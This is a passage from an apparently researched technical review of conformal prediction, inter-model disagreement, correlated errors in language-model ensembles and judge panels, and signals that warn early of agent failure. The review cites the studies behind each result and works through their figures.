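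|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| One threshold per species | 780 | 0 |
| Scores adjusted for how common each species is | 2.57 | 180 |

With one threshold for all species, a botanist would get a short list that usually includes the right species, because most pictures show common plants. But for 421 species, the list would omit the right answer at least half the time, and most threatened species are rare.

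The lists grow to 780 species because many species have fewer than nine calibration pictures, the minimum needed for 90% coverage, so those species appear on every list.

The adjusted score divides the model's probability for a species by that species' share of the training pictures. If the model gives 60% to a species that makes up 5% of the pictures and 10% to one that makes up 0.1%, the ratios are 12 and 100, so the rare species enters the list first. Ding and colleagues prove that, with exact probabilities, this ranking gives the highest average coverage across species for a given list length. The ranking does not guarantee coverage for any single species, and 180 species still have poor coverage.

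Averaging the common threshold with each species' own, and giving the latter 99% of the weight, cut the average list from 780 species to 7.6. The guarantee drops to 80% marginal coverage, although actual coverage stayed close to 90%.

### Records from other hospitals

Group thresholds guarantee coverage only if the new patients in each group resemble the calibration patients in that group. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the two sets of patients come from different hospitals. Its models predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital, using records from the first day. These records have gaps because doctors don't order every test for every patient, and hospitals differ in which tests they order.

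The researchers took 106,488 records from 82 American hospitals and used separate hospitals to train the models, choose a grouping, calibrate and test. They grouped the records by whether they included one particular measurement, chosen because its availability varied most between hospitals. They then measured how far coverage differed from 90% in the worse of the two groups.

Separate thresholds reduced this gap for all three models when the researchers pooled patients from all the test hospitals. The largest reduction was from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points. Separate thresholds also reduced the gap for all three models in a second collection, which covers six care units of a single hospital. But when the researchers measured the gap within each test hospital in the 82-hospital collection and averaged the results, the model that had improved by 1.9 points improved by only about 0.5. The improvement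 nearly vanished for another model, and the gap grew slightly for the third, by an amount that could be due to chance.

Pooling results across hospitals can hide low coverage at one of them. If coverage in a group is 84% at one hospital and 96% at another, and the group is the same size at both, the pooled figure meets a 90% target exactly. Pooling also gives more weight to the hospitals where a group is common. A hospital that wants to know its own coverage has to measure it on its own patients.

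You and colleagues found a more serious failure when they broke coverage down by outcome. For one of the models, overall coverage was 89.5%, but the sets included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so overall coverage could stay close to the target even though the sets missed most deaths. Calibrating by predicted risk and outcome together raised coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but 63.7% of patients then received the set {survives, dies}, which gives a doctor no information.

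### Weighting for a known shift

If the clinic in the opening example opened a branch where half the pictures were hard, coverage there would be only 0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 62% = 79.5%. The developer can correct for such a change by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new patients. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each case by how common its input is among the new patients, divided by how common it is in the calibration set. Hard pictures get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and easy ones 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The threshold is then the score at which the calibration cases, taken from the lowest score up, account for 90% of the total weight. (The total includes the new patient's own weight, which counts as an infinitely high score, just as the ordinary formula uses n+1 instead of n.)

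One test used 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a 90% coverage target and 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of new measurements from the same source, but only 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of test conditions. Weighting the calibration data to match the new mix brought coverage back to 90.8%.

Coverage also varied more from split to split, because a few heavily weighted cases set the threshold. The effective number of cases is roughly (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights), by a common rule of thumb. For 100 calibration pictures in the clinic example, this gives 100²/156.25 = 64.

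In the wing test the researchers supplied the true weights, but a clinic would have to estimate them from many unlabelled pictures from the new branch. The method also assumes that a given picture has the same chance of each diagnosis in both places, which might not be true if the branch used a different camera. No weight can make up for a kind of patient missing from the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar correction for label shift, where the share of each diagnosis changes but each disease looks the same as before. Its weights are based on how common each diagnosis is before and after the shift.

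Hullman warns that none of these methods works without knowledge of the shift. Even the most flexible version she knows of requires the developer to choose the family of shifts that the sets should withstand. The clinic also has to notice that conditions have changed, which a later section covers.

### Adjusting as outcomes arrive

If outcomes arrive soon after the predictions, a program can correct its coverage without knowing what has changed. Adaptive conformal inference, proposed by Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjusts the error rate it aims for after every case:

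α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here α is the long-run error rate the user wants, α(t) is the rate used to build the set for case t, and err(t) is 1 if that set missed the truth and 0 if it contained it. The step size γ controls how fast the program reacts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, the first four cases might go as follows.

| Case | α(t) | Set contained the truth? | α(t+1) |
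|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | No | 0.0955 |
| 2 | 0.0955 | Yes | 0.0960 |
| 3 | 0.0960 | Yes | 0.0965 |
| 4 | 0.0965 | No | 0.0920 |

A miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A success raises it by 0.0005. One miss in ten cases therefore leaves α(t) where it started, and a higher miss rate lowers it until the sets are large enough to bring the rate back to one in ten.

The long-run error rate approaches 10% on any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an opponent. If α(t) falls below 0, the program returns every label and cannot miss, so α(t) rises. If α(t) goes above 1, the program returns no labels and must miss, so α(t) falls. This keeps α(t) between −γ and 1+γ, so the average error rate cannot stay far above or below 10%. With the values above, the average error rate after T cases is within 181/T of the target. That is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 cases,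 but after 100 cases it is more than 100 percentage points, so the bound rules out no error rate.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks and compared it with a version that kept α(t) fixed at 0.1. Both versions refitted the forecasting model on the latest 1,250 trading days. Gibbs and Candès show detailed results for four stocks, which they picked because the fixed version clearly failed on them. The fixed version's coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell sharply during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage, averaged over about two years at a time, stayed within the range that chance alone would produce, and the method did well on all 12 stocks.

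The step size is hard to choose. A large step makes the prediction sets adjust quickly but swing between too large and too small, while a very small one hardly changes them. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) explains that the right size depends on how fast conditions are changing, which the user doesn't know in advance.

A stock's volatility is known the next day, but a biopsy result takes longer, and a patient whom the doctor sends home may never have a biopsy. If the program's prediction set had missed a melanoma in that patient, the miss would then go unrecorded. The guarantee is also an average over time, so coverage could be 90% over a year even if every miss involved the same kind of patient.

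### How many cases a claim needs

A clinic can check coverage or error rates on its own patients, but rare and serious errors take many cases to rule out. Suppose a clinic reviews n melanoma patients and finds that its system sent none of them home. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 299, so the clinic needs 299 melanoma patients without a single error to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is under 1%. The general formula for a rate δ is

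n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − δ), rounded up.

Showing that the error rate is under 5% takes 59 patients, and showing that it is under 0.1% takes 2,995. If one error occurs, the 1% claim requires 473 patients instead of 299. If one patient in 100 has melanoma, finding 299 patients with melanoma means following up about 30,000 people.

Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, encountered this limit in three collections of medical images. A prediction set can contain melanoma and still lead to the wrong action, so they also study the actions that follow from the sets. They define a severe error as a harmful action for a patient with a serious disease, such as routine follow-up for a melanoma. Their method chooses sets and actions together and penalizes actions that would be harmful if the patient had a serious disease. On chest X-rays, Wang and Dobriban's decision method from the previous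 section made severe errors in 4.68% of serious cases, and Li and Yu's method reduced this to 0.54%. The average loss roughly tripled, from 0.39 to 1.18, because more patients without a serious disease received precautionary care.

The researchers then asked which error rates their data could support. The table shows how many serious cases they would need to support each claim, even if the system made no errors.

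| Images | Serious cases available | Needed to claim under 5% | Needed to claim under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (COVID-19 and other lung disease) | 366 | 242 | 1,233 |
| Skin lesions | 344 | 199 | 1,015 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 65 | 180 | 918 |

The requirements are higher than 59 and 299 because Li and Yu compared many candidate policies and tested several claims about each. Testing more claims makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck, so they required stronger evidence for each. If they had tested a single policy on the X-rays, the 1% claim would have required 459 cases, which is still more than they had.

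The data supported the claim of an error rate under 5% for X-rays and for skin lesions as a whole, but did not support the claim of under 1% for any of the three. The observed error rates on separate test images were 0.50%, 0.87% and zero. Those rates may well be accurate, but the data cannot rule out a true rate above 1%.

Finding no errors in a small number of cases is weak evidence that the error rate is low. Only 42 of the 344 serious skin cases were squamous cell carcinoma, another skin cancer. The system made no severe errors on those 42, but the researchers could conclude only that its severe error rate for this cancer was below about 22%. Even a clinic testing this claim alone could show only that the rate was below 7%.

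### Two clinics, two answers

The set for a given patient also depends on which calibration cases the clinic happened to collect. Two clinics could calibrate the same classifier on separate samples from the same population, each with a valid 90% guarantee, and give the same patient different sets. Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis (2026) prove in *Replicable Conformal Prediction* that when scores vary continuously, two such calibrations never produce exactly the same threshold.

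They measured how much this matters by calibrating the same model twice on independent samples. On ImageNet, the two versions gave the same set for 65% of photographs. Part of the difference came from random numbers in the scoring rule, and agreement rose to 87% when both versions used the same random numbers. For four small language models, where the set lists possible next tokens, the two versions agreed on only 24% to 55% of passages even with shared random numbers. These sets contain dozens or hundreds of tokens, so a tiny change in the threshold usually adds or removes a few.

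A supplier can exploit this variation by recalibrating many times and keeping the version with the lowest coverage, which also has the shortest lists. An auditor who looked only at the final threshold would see nothing wrong. Papamichalis and colleagues simulated this with 25,000 calibration cases and 20 recalibrations of a classifier. Coverage of the chosen version averaged 89.2% instead of 90%, a small loss because the calibration set was large. With 99 calibration cases, coverage varies by about three percentage points from one calibration to the next, and the same selection would lower it to roughly 84%.

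The proposed remedy rounds the threshold up to the next point on a grid that all the analysts share, so that small differences between samples usually disappear. Rounding up can only enlarge the sets, so the coverage guarantee still holds. With a target of identical classifiers in 90% of pairs, the sets grew by 17% on ImageNet and by more than half on three of the language models. On the fourth, which has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, they became twelve times as large. The remedy works worst for small hospitals: on heart-disease records from four hospitals, with roughly 120 to 200 calibration patients each, the rounded sets contained an average of 1.7 to 1.9 of the two possible answers.

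## Does agreement between models mean they are right?

Disagreement between models has no guarantee like that of a conformal prediction set, but under one condition the disagreement rate equals the models' error rate. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on the same pictures and changed only the random starting weights. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way to train a neural network.) They counted how often two of these networks gave different labels to new pictures, which can be done without knowing the correct labels.

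If two networks are each wrong on a third of the pictures, their disagreement rate could be anywhere from zero, if they make identical mistakes, to two thirds, if they never fail on the same picture. In one test on small photographs, the average error rate was 33.7% and the disagreement rate was 30.7%. If a clinic could rely on the two rates being this close, it could use the disagreement rate to estimate how often its classifier is wrong on new patients, without doing biopsies.

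### Why disagreement can equal error

If a share q of all the networks that the training procedure could produce label a picture "benign" and the rest label it "malignant", two of these networks drawn at random disagree on that picture with probability 2q(1−q).

Now suppose that the ensemble is calibrated by class, so that a share q of these pictures really are benign. A random network is wrong with probability 1−q on the benign ones and q on the malignant ones. Its error rate is therefore

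q(1−q) + (1−q)q = 2q(1−q),

the same as the disagreement rate. If q is 0.8, both are 32%. The equality holds for every value of q, so it holds for the pictures as a whole.

Disagreement matches the error rate only across the whole set of pictures. On individual pictures it is often higher or lower, and the differences cancel out. A clinic would learn that a third of the answers were wrong, but not which ones.

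The condition also rules out the mistakes that worry a doctor most, where every network calls a malignant lesion benign. When all the networks say "benign", q is 1, and calibration requires every one of those lesions to be benign. The theorem therefore cannot show that unanimous models are right, because it assumes they are.

Jiang and colleagues found cases where the equality between disagreement and error rate fails. They trained networks on one style of image (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks first trained on a large photograph collection, disagreement was close to the error rate for most combinations of styles, but not for three, including training on photographs and testing on sketches.

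Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, tested the calibration condition in an ensemble of 25 networks. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose, even on familiar kinds of pictures, and it was worse overall on unfamiliar ones. The condition therefore holds least well where a warning would be most useful. Kirsch and Gal also call the method circular, because checking the calibration requires labelled cases from the new setting, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. In their tests, the error rate still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, so the pattern held even where the theorem does not explain it.

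The theorem also doesn't explain why the experiments needed only one pair of networks, since it covers the average over all pairs. Jiang and Baek (2022) call this an open problem in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, their account of the work for general readers.

### How often two models accept the same false claim

Suppose two models each judge whether a claim is true. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The covariance of two yes-or-no events is the probability that both happen minus the product of their separate probabilities. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)), gives ρ. Rearranging gives the rate of false agreement:

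P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1−p₁)) √(p₂(1−p₂)).

The table applies the formula to two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. Its last column shows the share of the better model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing.

| Correlation of errors | False claims both accept | Better model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
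| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 0% |

A correlation of 0.3 between two models' errors makes shared errors about five times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. An operator who expected the second model to catch nine in ten of the first model's errors would find that it caught five in ten.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to 15 downloadable language models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged fixed claims from five datasets. The researchers took each model's verdict in two ways, from the probability it gave to answering "Yes" and from a probe, a simple classifier they trained on the model's internal activations to tell true claims from false ones.

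Because the models tended to say "Yes" too readily, the researchers adjusted the outputs to accept claims as often as the probes did. Pairs of models then accepted 13.3% of false claims together when judged by their outputs, and 9.1% when judged by the probes. The improvement came from accuracy, as the p₁p₂ term fell from 9.3% to 5.4% while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. Even with probes, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

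### Proving shared errors without labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without that knowledge, that models share some errors. They give the models two claims of which exactly one is true, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, because both have accepted the false one. The fraction of claim pairs on which this happens is the "consistency floor", a lower bound on false agreement.

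Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of the 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other four, both models reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look exactly like correct ones.

Further analysis of the answers cannot raise this lower bound without extra assumptions, because the consumer would see the same answers if the other claim in each of those four pairs were true and the models were right. For the same reason, the only upper bound available without labels is the rate at which the two models accept the same claim.

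With the bias towards "Yes" removed, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of the false agreement between outputs, depending on the dataset. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, but the floor could certify only 2% to 11%. The method works worst for the models developers would most like to use, because a model that rarely contradicts itself has a floor near zero, however many errors it shares with other models.

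The floor also doesn't identify most of the false claims. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector to rank the claims that both probes accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the datasets it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on others. A simpler ranking, by how close the less certain probe was to its decision threshold, needed no extra labels and scored 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the type of probe. Reading both models' activations was no better than reading one model's. Ranking the claims with more accurate probes worked best, at 0.90, and one such probe found more of the shared errors than comparing two weaker ones did.

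All the claims were short and fixed in advance, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the six models that offer it. Errors may overlap more when one model checks another's writing.

### Mixing model families

In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different developers lowered the correlation between their errors but hardly changed the rate of false agreement. The correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with the other. False agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second.

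The reason is that correlation contributes only about half of false agreement in the formula. Reducing correlation by a fifth or a quarter therefore lowers false agreement by roughly one percentage point, and a slightly less accurate partner can cancel that gain. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would gain far more by measuring particular pairs on labelled cases than by choosing a partner for its brand.

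This is compatible with the earlier finding that a second model catches errors that the first repeats with confidence. Those tests mostly compared using a second model with drawing more samples from the first, whereas both options here use two separate models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and when each was more accurate. On some benchmarks it reached 60%. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time.

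Part of the overlap in models' mistakes may come from the questions. Accurate models may fail mainly on hard questions, or give wrong answers that are nearly right. Better models also make fewer mistakes in total, so the number of shared mistakes can fall even as a second model catches a smaller fraction of the first model's mistakes.

### Votes and panels

A majority vote is the most common way to act on agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select that model's answer. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

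The developer was again a poor predictor of which models would differ. The models grouped more by ability than by company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested panels of models like those developers use to grade other models' answers. Nine models from seven families made judgments such as whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The table compares the votes in both studies with the best single model.

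| Task | Models voting | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence inference, first dataset | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence inference, second dataset | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

These comparisons slightly understate the value of voting, because identifying the best model requires labelled cases. The 15 models in the law test averaged about 75% accuracy, so someone who picked one at random would usually have done worse than the vote. But if 15 models that accurate made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

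Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)φ).

On the first dataset the correlation φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation and reduced the number of independent votes to 1.9. More elaborate ways of combining the verdicts recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, except for one unstable method, which recovered more on one dataset but did worse than a simple vote on another.

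Human panels did better than panels of models. On the three datasets with human labels, ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, although that estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Some of these items are ambiguous, so a few of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Unanimity was still informative, because accuracy fell to 63.1% when at least one judge dissented. A program could reasonably use dissent to decide what to check first, but it should not treat a unanimous verdict as proof.

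### When every model fails

With three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, a different pair of models misses each of the first three questions, and no model misses the fourth. In another case, all three models miss the first question, and a different single model misses each of the others. In both cases, every model misses two questions and every pair shares one miss. But a selector that always picked a correct answer when at least one model gave it would get all four questions right in the first case and only three in the second.

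If all the models are wrong on a share β of questions, then no method that picks one of their answers can be right more than 1−β of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this fact to argue that developers should measure joint failure directly. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, and Chen puts it between 3.0% and 8.1%.

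The question format strongly affected how often all the models failed together. On 79 graduate-level science questions, the models never all missed the same question when they chose from a list of options. When Chen removed the options and asked for a written answer, all the models failed on the same 10 questions. A list gives each model a chance of guessing correctly, so multiple-choice tests can make joint failure look rarer than it is in ordinary use.

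When all the models are wrong, an operator can't get the right answer by choosing among theirs. If they are wrong in different ways, the operator can still treat their disagreement as a warning. That warning is missing when they are wrong in the same way, as they usually were on Colombian law.

Chen also found that combining different models helps when they are similarly accurate. Three such models beat three samples from the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the repeated samples. When the three models were of unequal quality, their votes were on average less accurate than the best model alone, by two points on easier questions and ten on harder ones.

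### What an ensemble can and cannot see

Some mistakes are common to all the members because no model of that size and design can avoid them. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, separate this part of epistemic uncertainty from the part that disagreement can measure. They work with a language model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that actually comes next. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. For a calibrated model, everything above that minimum is epistemic uncertainty, and it has two parts:

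average member's loss − minimum = (average member's loss − ensemble's loss) + (ensemble's loss − minimum).

The first bracket, the visible part, is the improvement from pooling the members' predictions, and it is zero if they all predict the same thing. The second bracket, the invisible part, includes every error that the members share. If the average member's loss is 0.70, the ensemble's is 0.65 and the minimum is 0.30, then the visible part is 0.05 and the invisible part is 0.35. Disagreement then reflects only an eighth of the 0.40 gap between the average member's loss and the minimum.

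Both parts shrink as models grow, but at different rates. For pairs of Qwen models with N parameters, the visible part fell in proportion to N^−0.118 and the invisible part in proportion to N^−0.276. Making the models ten times larger would cut the visible part by 24% and the invisible part by 47%. In the example, the visible part would fall to 0.038 and the invisible part to 0.185, so the visible share would rise from 12.5% to about 17%. Across all families tested, the exponents ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 for the visible part and from 0.17 to 0.33 for the invisible part.

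As large models come to agree, the members of an ensemble disagree less, but their remaining ignorance shrinks faster, so disagreement captures a growing share of it. This counters the pessimistic view that ensembles lose their value as models converge. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that, among the larger public models, disagreement was better than a single model's entropy at identifying the passages with the most epistemic uncertainty.

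This reply depends on the minimum loss, which nobody knows exactly, and under some estimates of it the visible share grows only slowly. To judge individual passages, the researchers also had to use a reference model in place of the truth, and that model may make some of the same mistakes as the members. The result is compatible with the finding by Kim and colleagues that more accurate models make more similar errors, because that finding concerns matching wrong answers to exam questions, while the scaling laws concern average loss on ordinary text.

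### Members that share their training

Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so developers often train one model part of the way and then continue with several copies, each seeing the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that this removes much of the disagreement. Compared with fully separate training, the share lost is roughly

0.857 × (fraction of training shared)^0.445.

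When ensemble members shared the first tenth of training, they lost about 31% of their disagreement. Sharing half lost 63%, and sharing nine tenths lost 82%. Training small add-ons to one nearly finished model takes less compute, but it left only a quarter to a half as much disagreement as continuing to train full copies from the same point. Rewarding the members for differing made each less accurate and cancelled most of the benefit.

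In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested an extreme case, in which the ensemble members share all their training. People who run small models on their own computers often round the weights to save memory, which is called quantization. Khan and T compared a lightly rounded copy of a model with a more heavily rounded copy to see whether disagreement between them shows when the lightly rounded copy is wrong.

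Comparing a model's answers with those of a second copy whose weights had been rounded added almost nothing. On multiple-choice questions, the best disagreement score for a model with 0.6 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.682 for the entropy of the first copy's own answer, which requires no extra computation. Adding random noise to the weights was about as informative as rounding them. With very heavy rounding, the AUROC fell to 0.41, worse than chance, because the second copy answered almost at random and so disagreed most with the answers to which the first copy gave the highest probability. Asking the first copy again with the options in a different order worked better, at 0.732, but took about a third more computation than running the second copy.

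## Do the signals give early warning in language-model agents?

The tests in the previous section scored finished answers. A language-model agent works in steps, and at each one it may search the web, run a command or send a message, so a warning could come long before the final answer. Detecting a failure means judging a finished run, whereas predicting one means judging a run that an operator can still stop or correct.

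### Stated confidence in research agents

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, measured detection and prediction on the same runs. They gave five downloadable models, with 27 billion to one trillion parameters, 646 questions from BrowseComp (whose answers are hard to find on the web), its Chinese counterpart, and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). Each model attempted each question eight times, with a search engine, a page reader and a limit of 80 tool calls. Runs averaged 14 steps on Humanity's Last Exam and 32 on BrowseComp.

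At every step, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also computed four measures, such as entropy, from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. They tested how well each signal ranked failed runs above successful ones at eleven points in the run, from 0% to 100%.

At the end of the run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

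The wording of the question may not explain this. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues asked how likely the current step was to turn up useful information. In two other versions, they asked for the chance of reaching the right answer, and confidence was again weak until late in the run. Both of these versions were about the agent's current path, so they did not test a forecast that allows for a change of direction.

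Stated confidence is not a calibrated probability of success, even at the end of a run. Average confidence was 77% halfway through and still 65% at the end, although only 31% of the runs succeeded. People can still use stated confidence to rank answers for checking.

### Changes of direction

Li and colleagues attribute the late rise to agents abandoning one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with confidence of 70% and then 65%. It dropped that search and switched to the Nobel Prize, so its early confidence no longer applied. It then combined the clues, with confidence of 55%, and the next step led to the right man.

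The researchers counted such switches by looking for phrases like "let me try a different approach". This method missed about a quarter of the switches that human annotators found but almost never reported a false one. It found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run, and in 37% of runs on the exam.

Before the last switch in a run, the correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after that switch, it was 0.3 to 0.5. Hard questions could cause both more switching and poorer signals, so the researchers split one model's BrowseComp questions into three bands by how many of the eight runs on each question succeeded. The AUROC rose in every band, from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

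This evidence fits the explanation but does not rule out others. Five steps after the last switch, the agent is also five steps closer to its answer and may have found more evidence. Early signals were also weak on the exam, where most runs contained no detected switch. In addition, an operator cannot tell during a run whether a given switch will be the last.

Starting afresh is harder in coding tasks, because commands change files. On TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, agents switched an average of 2.1 times per run. The halfway AUROC of stated confidence was 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested there.

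### Disagreement across repeated runs

The eight attempts at each question form an ensemble, and one can measure how much their answers differ. The measures that Li and colleagues used compare completed answers or runs, so they cannot give a warning during the first run. They also take eight times the compute of a single run. The table gives the AUROC at completion, averaged over the two models used to compare the methods.

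| Signal | Runs needed | BrowseComp | Chinese counterpart | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence at the last step | 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning | 8 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average similarity of each answer to the others | 8 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Disagreement was the better signal only on the exam. For web research, a single confidence statement at the end was more accurate and took less computation. The spread of eight answers is also one number for the whole question, so it can show that the question is hard but not which runs went wrong.

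### An outside monitor

A separate model can monitor an agent for signs of failure that the agent's confidence does not reflect. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 read partial records of GLM-4.7's runs on BrowseComp and assess the risk of failure from patterns such as repeated unsuccessful searches. They did not give GLM-5.1 the later steps or the correct answer.

| AUROC by share of the run completed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
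|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside monitor | 0.622 | 0.663 | 0.680 | 0.727 | 0.767 | 0.806 |
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.555 | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.584 | 0.701 | 0.933 |

The monitor was the better signal until the end of a run, when the agent's own confidence became better. The demonstration was small, with one agent and one benchmark, and halfway through a run the monitor still ranked about a third of the pairs wrongly.

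### Early warning in customer-service dialogues

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, report much earlier warnings. They tested three commercial models, all now several generations old, on τ²-bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer with an airline booking, a shop order or a phone fault. TRACER gives each step four scores: the model's surprise at its own content words, repetition of its recent messages, mismatch between a tool call and its result, and mismatch between the agent's message and the customer's reply. The step's risk is the largest of the four after weighting. The risk of the dialogue is

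(1 − w) × (average risk of the worst steps) + w × (risk of the single worst step),

so one serious breakdown counts even if the rest of the conversation went smoothly.

Over whole dialogues, TRACER's AUROC ranged from 0.673 to 0.809 and was higher than every alternative's in all nine combinations of model and domain. The agent's stated confidence, which worked best at the end of a research run, was often useless here, with an AUROC between 0.290 and 0.683.

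The early-warning result is the share of failed dialogues in which the score crossed a threshold within the first 20% of the run. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, TRACER flagged 68.0% of failures in the airline domain, 97.3% in retail and 97.4% in telecom. This measure leaves out successful dialogues, so a method that raised an alarm at the first step of every dialogue would score 100%.

The AUROC gives a rough idea of the missing false alarms. Whenever a failure is above the threshold and a success is below it, the signal has ranked that pair correctly, so

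AUROC ≥ (share of failures flagged) × (share of successes not flagged).

In retail, the AUROC over whole dialogues was 0.673. If it was no higher a fifth of the way through, at least 31% of successful dialogues would have set off the alarm (1 − 0.673/0.973). If the scores of failures and successes also followed bell curves of equal width, about 90% of successful dialogues would have done so.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting conclusions.

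| | Li and colleagues | Tayebati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a question by searching the web | Resolve a customer's request |
| Effect of a wrong step | Little, because the agent can search again | May change a booking, an order or a phone setting |
| Signals | Stated confidence and word probabilities | Surprise, repetition and two kinds of mismatch |
| Measure of early warning | Ranking of failures against successes | Share of failures flagged |
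| Control for task difficulty | Three bands, for one model on one benchmark | None |

Run length is unlikely to explain the conflict. TRACER's median warning came as early as 3.3% of the way through a run, which is possible only in dialogues of at least 30 steps, about as long as a typical BrowseComp run. The task may matter, since a wrong change to a booking is harder to undo than a poor search. The signals may matter too, because repetition and failed tool calls resemble what the outside monitor checked for. But the different measures of early warning are enough to produce the conflict by themselves, because a signal with an AUROC of 0.60 can flag nearly every failure if its threshold is low enough.

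### Hard tasks and failing runs

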